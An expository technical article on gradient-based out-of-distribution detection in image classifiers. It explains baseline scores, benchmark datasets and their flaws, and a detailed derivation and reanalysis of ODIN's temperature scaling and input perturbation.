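# Gradient-based out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

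## The task, the classifier and its gradients

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike anything in a machine-learning model's training data. It is most often studied in image classifiers, neural networks that learn a fixed list of classes from labelled photographs and assign one of those classes to any image. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will therefore give a photograph of a house number a label such as "ship" or "frog". An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and flags such images so that a person can check them or the system can decline to answer.

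Gradient-based detectors use derivatives to identify out-of-distribution inputs. After the forward pass, in which the network turns an image into class probabilities, they compute a loss and backpropagate it, applying the chain rule backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each pixel or weight changed slightly. Training uses the same derivatives to update the weights, whereas a detector leaves the weights unchanged and examines the derivatives themselves. This takes extra computation, and the forward pass already provides several usable signs that an input is out of distribution, so an evaluation of any such detector needs to establish what its gradient adds to them.

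An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In practice, researchers draw the line by class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared benchmark for the field, treats a blurred dog as ID for a classifier that knows dogs, because "dog" is still the right answer. The task overlaps with open-set recognition, which usually holds back some classes of a dataset and tests on those, while OOD tests more often use a different dataset (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Most of the detectors that follow are post-hoc: they work on a finished classifier without retraining it. One could instead train on examples of OOD images, but *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural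 Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) rejected that approach because there are endlessly many possible OOD images.

### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

The last layer of a typical classifier receives a feature vector h, the network's internal summary of the image, and computes one number per class, the logits: f = Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b a vector of constants. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

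pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

These probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With three classes, a top logit 2.9 above the other two gives a probability of 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

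Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input x to a ReLU network is multiplied by a growing factor α, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. The ReLU function keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one region and stays there as α grows. From that point every logit changes linearly with α, and the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem requires one mild condition, that no two classes share the same linear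 part in any region.

The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, but experiments in the same work suggest that overconfidence also occurs within the valid pixel range. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, scaling random noise by a median factor of 8.1 raised the classifier's confidence to 99.9%. When Hein and colleagues brought the scaled noise back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. The problem is milder on ordinary images. The classifier's mean top probability was 0.949 on its own test set, 0.800 on SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and 0.764 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes). The classifier is therefore overconfident on unfamiliar images, but on average a little less confident than on familiar ones, and a detector can use this difference.

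### From a score to a detector

A detector computes a score S(x), where a higher value means the input is more likely ID, and compares it with a threshold γ. It accepts the input as ID if S(x) ≥ γ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Setting γ requires only ID data, because one picks it so that a high share of ID inputs, usually 95%, passes.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass at that same threshold, which rejects 5% of ID inputs. Lower is better. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores above a randomly chosen OOD input. An AUROC of 50% is chance, 100% is perfect separation, and a value below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to score higher than ID inputs.

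The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. When Hein and colleagues used top probability as the score for their CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC was a respectable 85.0%, but the FPR95 was 78.3%, meaning that more than three quarters of the SVHN images were accepted as ID. FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical ID inputs, because the threshold must be low enough to accept 95% of all ID inputs.

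Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers differ on which class is positive. Most papers in this literature count ID inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged.

### Three scores from the forward pass

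Any gradient method has to beat scores that need no gradient. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

It is simply the probability of the predicted class. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits before softmax normalises them:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

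The energy itself is the negative of this quantity; the sign here gives ID inputs higher scores. This score behaves like a smooth version of the largest logit, and it is high when at least one class receives strong evidence in absolute terms. The logarithm of MSP is the largest logit minus this score: log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ fₖ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves it unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD sets, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0%, though the average AUROC rose by only one point.

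The Mahalanobis score skips the class outputs and works on features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μₖ of each class over the training set and one covariance matrix V that all classes share:

S(x) = maxₖ −(h − μₖ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

This score is the negative squared distance from h to the nearest class mean, with deviations weighted less in directions where training features vary a lot. It was designed to catch images that are far from every training example but also far from the decision boundary, where softmax confidence is high. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, the score had an FPR95 of 45.5% using only the final features, compared with 67.5% for MSP.

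Both kinds of score are proxies, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that they are the wrong ones. An ID photograph can be hard to classify or have a feature vector far from its class mean, so either score can mistake it for OOD. They argue that such errors are irreducible, even with larger models or scores that combine features with logits. The objection matters for gradients too, because the gradient of the classifier's loss is computed from the same network, trained for the same purpose.

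### The usual tests

No one can sample from "everything else", so researchers pair an ID dataset with a handful of other datasets and treat those as OOD.

The small-scale tests use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32 pixels square. Hendrycks and Gimpel used scene photographs and Gaussian noise as OOD data. Liang and colleagues used TinyImageNet (a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection), the scene collections LSUN and iSUN, and two kinds of noise. Later work grades the OOD sets by difficulty. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD, because they also show distinct objects, and handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and scenes as far-OOD. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, still lists much the same datasets.

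The large-scale test takes as ID the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled four OOD sets for it:

- iNaturalist: 10,000 images from 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1k
- SUN: 10,000 images from 50 scene categories, such as forest and iceberg
- Places: 10,000 images from 50 categories of a second scene collection
- Textures: all 5,640 images of a collection of surface patterns

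MSP does much worse with more classes. When Huang and Li trained classifiers on ImageNet subsets of growing size, its FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with all 1,000. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) tested the forward-pass scores on one ResNet classifier. The next table gives their results on the full test, with FPR95 and then AUROC in each cell, both in percent.

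| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.7 / 87.6 | 80.0 / 78.3 | 81.4 / 76.8 | 82.7 / 74.5 | 77.0 / 79.3 |
| Energy | 64.9 / 88.5 | 65.3 / 85.3 | 73.0 / 81.4 | 80.9 / 75.8 | 71.0 / 82.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.3 / 46.3 | 88.4 / 65.2 | 89.8 / 64.5 | 52.2 / 72.1 | 81.7 / 62.0 |

The Mahalanobis score is useful on CIFAR-10 but performs worse than chance on iNaturalist. Huang and colleagues suspect that fitting Gaussians is less workable with 1,000 classes than with ten. On Textures, the Mahalanobis score has the best FPR95 of the three scores but the worst AUROC, so their ranking there depends on the metric.

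Some of these sets also contain many objects from the ImageNet classes they are meant to exclude. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen OOD sets. Objects from ImageNet-1k classes appeared in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist. They did not count SUN, but Huang and Li describe its coverage as similar to that of Places. Some class labels overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other overlaps are incidental, such as the zebras in the "striped" category of Textures.

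Because of this, even a detector that accepted 95% of the Places images that show an ImageNet object and rejected all the others would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places. The detector that Huang and Li proposed in *MOS* reached 49.5%, so it must have rejected a fair number of images that contain ImageNet classes, and the benchmark counts those rejections as successes. The benchmark also penalizes a stronger classifier for recognizing the oranges in the background. Differences of a few points on Places therefore mean little, and iNaturalist is the most trustworthy of the three sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked.

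Newer test sets rely on manual inspection. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, with each image checked for ImageNet objects. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Most gradient papers up to 2022 used the four older sets or CIFAR.

### Input gradients and weight gradients

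A network's loss has a gradient with respect to the image and another with respect to the weights. The input gradient has one entry per pixel value, 3,072 for a colour image in CIFAR-10, and describes how the loss responds to small changes in the image. ODIN, the 2017 detector of Liang and colleagues, uses it to change the image slightly before computing a softmax score. The weight gradient has one entry per weight and describes how the loss on a single image responds to small changes in the network. GradNorm, from Huang and colleagues, uses the size of this gradient as its score. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) also divides earlier methods into those that use input gradients and those that use weight gradients.

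For the last layer, the weight gradient has a form simple enough to write out in full. The loss is normally the cross-entropy between a target distribution y and the prediction p:

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

In training, y puts all its weight on the correct label. A new image has no label, so the designer of the detector has to choose y. Substituting the softmax formula, and using the fact that the targets add up to one, gives

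L = −Σₖ yₖ fₖ + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit fₖ is −yₖ. The derivative of the second is exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), which is pₖ again. So ∂L/∂fₖ = pₖ − yₖ, and the vector p − y is the error vector. Next, the weight Wₖⱼ connects feature j to class k and enters the loss only through fₖ, where it multiplies hⱼ. By the chain rule ∂L/∂Wₖⱼ = (pₖ − yₖ)hⱼ, or for the whole matrix at once:

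∂L/∂W = (p − y)hᵀ

This is an outer product, so every entry is one component of the error vector times one component of the feature vector. A last layer with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features has about two million weights, but once y is fixed, its gradient depends on only 3,048 numbers, which the forward pass has already computed.

Gradients in earlier layers are harder to interpret. Backpropagation computes ∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y) and passes it back through those layers, so the gradients there also depend on the earlier weights and activations. They are all still computed from the error vector p − y, so if p equals y, every gradient in the network is zero, including the input gradient.

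The outer product also makes the size of the last-layer gradient easy to compute. Adding up the absolute values of all its entries (the L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁) gives ‖p − y‖₁ · ‖h‖₁. What happens to the first factor depends on the target:

- If y is the predicted class, ‖p − y‖₁ = 2(1 − maxₖ pₖ). The gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident.
- If y is uniform over K classes, ‖p − y‖₁ = Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|. This is zero for a completely undecided prediction and grows with confidence.

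A confident ID input therefore tends to have a small gradient when the target is the predicted class and a large one when the target is uniform. A detector that uses the predicted class has to flip the sign of its score so that higher scores still mean ID.

### Three inputs to follow

A toy classifier with three classes and three features makes the differences between detectors concrete. It receives one ID input and two OOD inputs.

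| Input | Status | Feature vector h | Probabilities p | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | (3, 1, 0) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.90 |
| B | OOD | (1, 0, 2) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.90 |
| C | OOD | (0, 1, 2) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.50 |

The three feature vectors are linearly independent, so some weight matrix produces exactly these probabilities. The example does not specify the absolute level of the logits, so it does not determine the energy scores.

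With MSP, any threshold between 0.50 and 0.90 accepts A and flags C. But A and B both score 0.90, so neither MSP nor any other score computed from p alone can separate them. The threshold has to accept A, so it also accepts B, and half of the OOD inputs pass. The AUROC is 75% if a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

Now take A's gradient. With the predicted class as target, y = (1, 0, 0) and the error vector is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05). With the uniform target, y = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the error vector is (0.57, −0.28, −0.28) after rounding. Multiplying each by hᵀ = (3, 1, 0) gives two matrices, with one row per class and one column per feature:

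```
Target: predicted class        Target: uniform

[ -0.30   -0.10   0 ]          [  1.70    0.57   0 ]
[  0.15    0.05   0 ]          [ -0.85   -0.28   0 ]
[  0.15    0.05   0 ]          [ -0.85   -0.28   0 ]

L1 norm: 0.80                  L1 norm: 4.53
```

For the same image and network, switching the target from the predicted class to the uniform distribution makes the gradient more than five times as large and reverses the sign of every non-zero entry. For C, where the prediction is less confident, the same switch reduces the L1 norm of the error vector from 1.00 to 0.33.

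Inputs A and B share p, so they have the same error vectors and their gradient matrices can differ only through h. The third column is zero in A's matrix. In B's matrix, the second column is zero and the third has the largest entries.

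## ODIN, 2017: temperature scaling and input perturbation

ODIN (Out-of-Distribution detector for Neural networks) is designed to separate even inputs with identical class probabilities, such as A and B in the toy example. Liang and colleagues change each image very slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident, then measure the new confidence. If the change raises confidence more for ID images than for OOD images, the scores of the two groups move apart.

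ODIN adds input perturbation and temperature scaling to MSP. Temperature scaling needs no gradient, and it accounts for most of the improvement on the natural-image tests where the two effects can be separated. Published comparisons usually report a single number for ODIN, which makes it easy to overestimate how much the gradient contributes.

### The procedure

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax:

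pₖ(x; T) = exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A larger T brings the probabilities closer together but never changes which class has the highest one. ODIN then processes an image x as follows:

1. Run the network on x and note the predicted class c.
2. Divide the logits by T and compute log p_c(x; T), the logarithm of the top softmax score.
3. Backpropagate this quantity to the pixels to get the input gradient g = ∇ₓ log p_c(x; T).
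4. Move every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where g is positive and down where it is negative: x̃ = x + ε · sign(g).
5. Run the network on x̃, divide the new logits by T and take the largest softmax probability as the score: S(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x̃; T).
6. Accept x as ID if S(x) reaches the threshold γ, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

Since log p_c is the negative cross-entropy loss with the predicted class as target, the ordinary training loss is enough to compute g. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while MSP takes a single forward pass. ODIN uses the modified image only for detection, and the classifier still labels accepted images from the originals, so classification accuracy does not change.

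The perturbation is tiny. In the published code for *ODIN*, ε refers to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so one level is about 0.004 on that scale. This is also the largest ε in the search that Liang and colleagues describe. Their usual setting for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, 0.0014, is about a third of a level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to store.

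Step 4 is an adversarial attack run in reverse. In the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2015, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true label and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises this loss. This lowers the score of the correct class, often enough to change the prediction. ODIN instead raises the score of the class the network already predicts, so it needs no label.

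### What a high temperature does

Liang and colleagues used T = 1000 in most of their experiments. With ten classes and logits of ordinary size, this gives every image a top probability barely above 0.10. A detector can still use these scores because it only needs to rank images correctly, and the ranking at T = 1000 differs from the ranking at T = 1. Huang and colleagues point out that such a score may no longer be meaningful as a measure of confidence. They contrast it with calibration, which uses a much milder temperature to make a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right.

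The difference comes from the gaps between logits. Write Δᵢ = f_c − fᵢ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_c/T) gives

p_c(x; T) = 1 / Σᵢ exp(−Δᵢ/T)

When T is large, every exponent is small, and a Taylor expansion gives exp(−Δᵢ/T) ≈ 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/(2T²). Adding this up over all K classes, where the gap of the top class to itself is zero, gives

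p_c(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − ((K − 1)/T) · [U₁ − U₂/(2T)])

Here U₁ is the mean of the gaps Δᵢ over the other K − 1 classes, and U₂ is the mean of their squares. The score rises with U₁ and falls with U₂. Since U₂ equals U₁² plus the variance of the gaps, if two images have the same mean gap, U₂ is larger for the one whose logits for the other classes are more spread out.

Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps the detector. But among images with equal U₁, ID images tended to have a larger U₂, which lowers their scores. This is probably because some training classes resemble each other and others do not. A photograph of a dog gives the class "cat" a fairly high logit and the class "truck" a very low one, while an unfamiliar image may give similar logits to all classes except the top one. The formula divides U₂ by 2T, so a high temperature reduces the effect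 of this term.

Suppose a classifier has four classes: dog, cat, car and truck. On an ID photograph of a dog, the top logit is 1 above "cat", 12 above "car" and 14 above "truck". On an OOD image, the top logit is 3 above each of the others. At T = 1, the dog gets a top probability of 0.73 and the OOD image gets 0.87, so MSP ranks them in the wrong order. At T = 1000, the scores are 0.2517 and 0.2506, and the order is correct, as it already is at T = 2. The dog's score at T = 1 depends almost entirely on the gap to "cat", because exp(−12) adds next to nothing to the softmax sum. At T = 1000, the three gaps count about equally, so the score depends mainly on their mean, which is 9 for the dog and 3 for the OOD image.

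Raising T further soon stops making a difference. Liang and colleagues proved that, with no perturbation, the detection error approaches a limit as T grows, and that this limit depends on the network only through U₁. Salehi and colleagues also describe ODIN as insensitive to T once T is large enough for the approximation to hold.

This limit has a very simple form. The gaps add up to K·f_c − Σᵢ fᵢ, so

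U₁ = (K/(K − 1)) · (f_c − f̄)

where f̄ is the average of all K logits. At a high temperature and without the perturbation, ODIN therefore ranks images by the top logit minus the average logit. Anyone could compute this directly from the forward pass, with no softmax or temperature. Like MSP, it ignores the absolute level of the logits.

### What the perturbation adds

Only the perturbation uses the gradient. For a small change d to the image, the log score changes by approximately Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ, summed over the pixel values. ODIN sets dⱼ = ε · sign(gⱼ), so each pixel value contributes ε|gⱼ| and all the contributions are positive:

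log p_c(x̃; T) ≈ log p_c(x; T) + ε‖g‖₁

To first order, no other change of at most ε per pixel would raise the log score more. The second forward pass therefore roughly measures the size of the input gradient and adds it to the original score. The gradient's direction determines which way each pixel moves, but only its L1 norm appears in the result.

The two analyses fit together. For large T, the expansion above gives log p_c ≈ −log K + ((K − 1)/(KT)) · U₁, so the input gradient g is approximately ((K − 1)/(KT)) · ∇ₓU₁. Substituting both into the first-order formula gives

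log S(x) ≈ −log K + ((K − 1)/(KT)) · [U₁ + ε‖∇ₓU₁‖₁]

K and T are the same for every image, so only the expression in square brackets affects the ranking. At a high temperature, ODIN ranks images by the mean logit gap plus ε times the size of that gap's gradient.

The second term can separate inputs that have identical probabilities, such as A and B. Both have probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), so the top logit is log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 above each of the others, U₁ is 2.89 for both, and changing the temperature cannot separate them. Suppose that the gradient of the gap has an L1 norm of 1,000 for A and 300 for B, and that ε is 0.0014.

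| | A (ID) | B (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit gap U₁ | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| L1 norm of the gap's gradient | 1,000 | 300 |
| ε times the norm | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Gap plus gradient term | 4.29 | 3.31 |
| Score at T = 1000 before the perturbation | 0.33398 | 0.33398 |
| Score at T = 1000 after the perturbation | 0.33429 | 0.33407 |

A threshold of 0.3342 now accepts A and flags B. Input C, whose mean gap is only 0.71, would still have the lowest score unless it had a much larger gradient. But if the gradient norms of A and B were swapped, the same procedure would score B above A, and any threshold that accepted A would also accept B.

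Temperature also affects the gradient itself. Without any approximation,

g = (1/T) · Σᵢ pᵢ(x; T) · ∇ₓ(f_c − fᵢ)

At T = 1, the error vector is close to zero for a confident prediction, so the gradient nearly vanishes even if the logits respond steeply to the pixels. A top probability of 0.999 also has almost no room to rise. At T = 1000, every pᵢ is close to 1/K for every image, so the gradient depends almost entirely on how steeply the logit gaps change with the pixels, not on the prediction's confidence.

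The first-order formula holds only for small steps. When Liang and colleagues raised ε to 0.008 at T = 1000, detection got worse, which they attribute to the higher-order terms that the formula leaves out.

The ODIN paper also proves two theorems about the method. The first is that a sufficiently high temperature never gives a higher detection error than MSP, and the second is that adding a perturbation of the right size then gives a strictly lower error. Both theorems assume that the average gap between the runner-up class and the classes below it is larger for every ID image than for every OOD image, by more than 2 log(K − 1), or about 4.4 for ten classes. This is a very demanding assumption, under which thresholding the gap alone would detect OOD images without error. The second theorem also assumes that ID images have larger input gradients on average. The theorems therefore give little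 reason to expect ODIN to work on real images, where the size of the gradients has to be measured.

### Which images respond more strongly

Later descriptions of ODIN disagree about whether the perturbation affects ID or OOD inputs more. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) write in an appendix to *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* that ODIN follows the intuition that OOD inputs may be more sensitive, so that a perturbation changes the classifier's output more. By contrast, Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, credit Liang and colleagues with observing that the perturbation can have a stronger effect on ID images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) gives the same account, and *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) describes the perturbation as "far more effective" on ID samples.

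The original measurements support the second reading. Liang and colleagues computed the L1 norm of the input gradient for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger norms than images from most of the OOD sets. They also compared ID and OOD images with equal softmax scores, as with A and B, and again the ID images tended to have larger gradients. ODIN depends on this difference because the perturbation raises every image's score. If OOD images were more sensitive, their scores would rise more and the gap between the two groups would shrink.

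One OOD set, patches cropped from the LSUN scene photographs, did not follow the pattern. Its gradient norms were not smaller than those for CIFAR-10 images, so if the explanation is right, the perturbation should not help. When Liang and colleagues tuned ε for this set, the best value was zero on all three networks they had trained on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.0014, which worked well on the other sets, raised one network's FPR95 on the LSUN patches from 8.1% to 13.8%.

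This result for the LSUN patches changes with the training data. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, the same patches required an ε of 0.0038, the largest value for any OOD set. Whether ID images are more sensitive than OOD images depends on the combination of network, training data and OOD data.

The intuition that Dauncey and colleagues attribute to ODIN is reasonable for other gradients. Their own detector uses the weight gradients of models that generate images, which they expect to be larger for OOD data because training has already flattened the loss around the training data. A classifier at T = 1 can show a similar pattern, because a confident prediction makes the gradient small. ODIN's high temperature removes this effect. Presumably a network that has learned to respond to the details of its training classes then has larger gradients on images that contain such details, though the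 measurements do not establish the cause.

### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues tested two standard image classifiers, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet. They trained each separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Wide ResNet was slightly more accurate, with test errors of 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.8% and 22.4% for the DenseNet.

The ODIN paper uses two OOD sets from TinyImageNet and two from LSUN. The "cropped" sets contain random patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the "resized" sets contain whole photographs shrunk to that size. The paper also uses shrunken iSUN photographs and two kinds of generated random noise.

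ODIN has two settings, T and ε. For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images to pick T from ten values between 1 and 1000, and ε from 21 evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.004. They chose the combination with the lowest detection error, which is the share of images misclassified at the best threshold if ID and OOD images are equally common. They then tested on the remaining images. The table gives the FPR95 of MSP followed by that of ODIN, in percent.

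| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8 → 7.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 → 3.8 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
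| iSUN | 37.2 → 6.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 82.7 → 57.3 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 88.3 → 0.5 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 98.2 → 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 99.2 → 1.0 |

ODIN beat MSP in every cell. The best-known result, the drop from 34.7% to 4.3%, is also one of the largest proportional gains on natural images. On the same OOD set, the Wide ResNet improved only from 38.9% to 23.4%, even though it is the more accurate classifier.

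For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with resized TinyImageNet as OOD data, FPR95 fell by 20 points but AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. But for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC on the same OOD set rose from 70.4% to 90.7%, so the improvement there extended across the whole range of thresholds.

The cropped sets were much easier to detect than the resized ones with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Liang and colleagues link this to how far each OOD set lies from the training data, which they measured with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two collections of images. The cropped sets were about 0.4 from CIFAR-100, while the resized ones and iSUN were about 0.1. A small patch often shows only a texture or part of an object, whereas a shrunken photograph has an overall composition more like that of a CIFAR image.

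Near-OOD images were harder still. Liang and colleagues trained on 80 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as OOD. ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. They illustrate the difficulty with the network's outputs for an apple, which belonged to a training class, and a red pepper, which did not. The outputs were quite similar, and for both images the second and third largest were close to the largest.

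ODIN barely reduced FPR95, from 81.8% to 81.4%, when a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 fell further, from 57.1% to 47.2%, but this was still far worse than the results on scenes and noise.

ODIN also tends to reject ID images that are hard to classify. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the DenseNet correctly classified about 98.5% of the accepted images but around 82% of the rejected ones. This fits Li and colleagues' objection that such scores don't distinguish difficult images from unfamiliar ones.

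The comparison with MSP is also somewhat uneven, because ODIN had 1,000 images from each OOD set for tuning and MSP has nothing to tune. In deployment, nobody would have a sample of the OOD images in advance. *Generalized ODIN* includes a way to choose ε from ID data alone.

Liang and colleagues checked how much the choice of tuning set mattered by tuning on one OOD set and testing on the others. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on any set except cropped LSUN gave the same results. The Wide ResNet was more sensitive, with an FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet between 23.4% and 27.1%. Even 27.1% is well below MSP's 38.9%, so access to the right OOD set does not explain most of the gain on these far-OOD images. The same settings may not suit near-OOD images. For the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, tuning selected T = 1 and an ε of at most 0.0002, which makes ODIN almost identical to MSP.

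### Separating the temperature from the perturbation

The cross-tuning experiment also separates the effects of ODIN's two components. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the reported settings for cropped LSUN are T = 1000 and ε = 0, so tests of the other OOD sets with those settings measure the effect of temperature scaling without any gradient. The next table compares these results with those from tests that added a perturbation, with ε = 0.0014 for the DenseNet and 0.0006 for the Wide ResNet. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

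| OOD set | DenseNet: MSP | T only | T and ε | Wide ResNet: MSP | T only | T and ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 23.4 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 35.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 40.6 | 28.9 | 21.9 |
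| Average | 37.1 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 23.4 |

On average, temperature scaling alone accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement on the DenseNet and three quarters on the Wide ResNet. In the headline case, it reduces FPR95 from 34.7% to 6.6%, and the perturbation lowers it by another 2.3 points. Salehi and colleagues also conclude that temperature scaling can improve separation more than the perturbation does.

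Excluding cropped LSUN, the perturbation cut the DenseNet's average FPR95 from 11.1% to 5.7%, removing about half of the errors that remained after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling alone amounts to ranking images by the top logit minus the average logit, so this further reduction is the part of ODIN's result that comes from the gradient. On cropped LSUN, the perturbation made detection worse for both networks.

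On random noise, the perturbation may account for nearly all of ODIN's improvement. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues list T = 1 as the best temperature for both kinds of noise, with an ε of 0.0024 for uniform and 0.0028 for Gaussian noise. If these settings produced the main results, the perturbation alone cut FPR95 from 88.3% to 0.5% on uniform noise and from 95.4% to 0.2% on Gaussian noise. This is uncertain because the instructions published with the code give T = 1000 for every OOD set.

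In other cases, ODIN used no gradient. Liang and colleagues set T to 1000 and ε to zero for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Huang and colleagues also set ε to zero on ImageNet, after finding that the perturbation brought no further improvement there.

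## Whether perturbing the input helps: retests and successors, 2018 to 2026

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's step size ε on images from each OOD set they tested, which is impossible in deployment. They found that the choice of tuning set usually made little difference, but they checked this only on far-OOD sets. Later researchers chose ε without OOD images and retested the perturbation on larger photographs. Others perturbed the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

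### Choosing ε from ID images alone

*Generalized ODIN* keeps ODIN's perturbation but changes how ε is found. It fixes T at 1000, tries six step sizes on a validation set of ID images, and keeps the one that gives these images the highest total score:

ε* = arg max over ε of Σ S(x + ε · sign(∇ₓS(x)))

The rule needs neither OOD images nor class labels. It also produces a single ε for all OOD sets.

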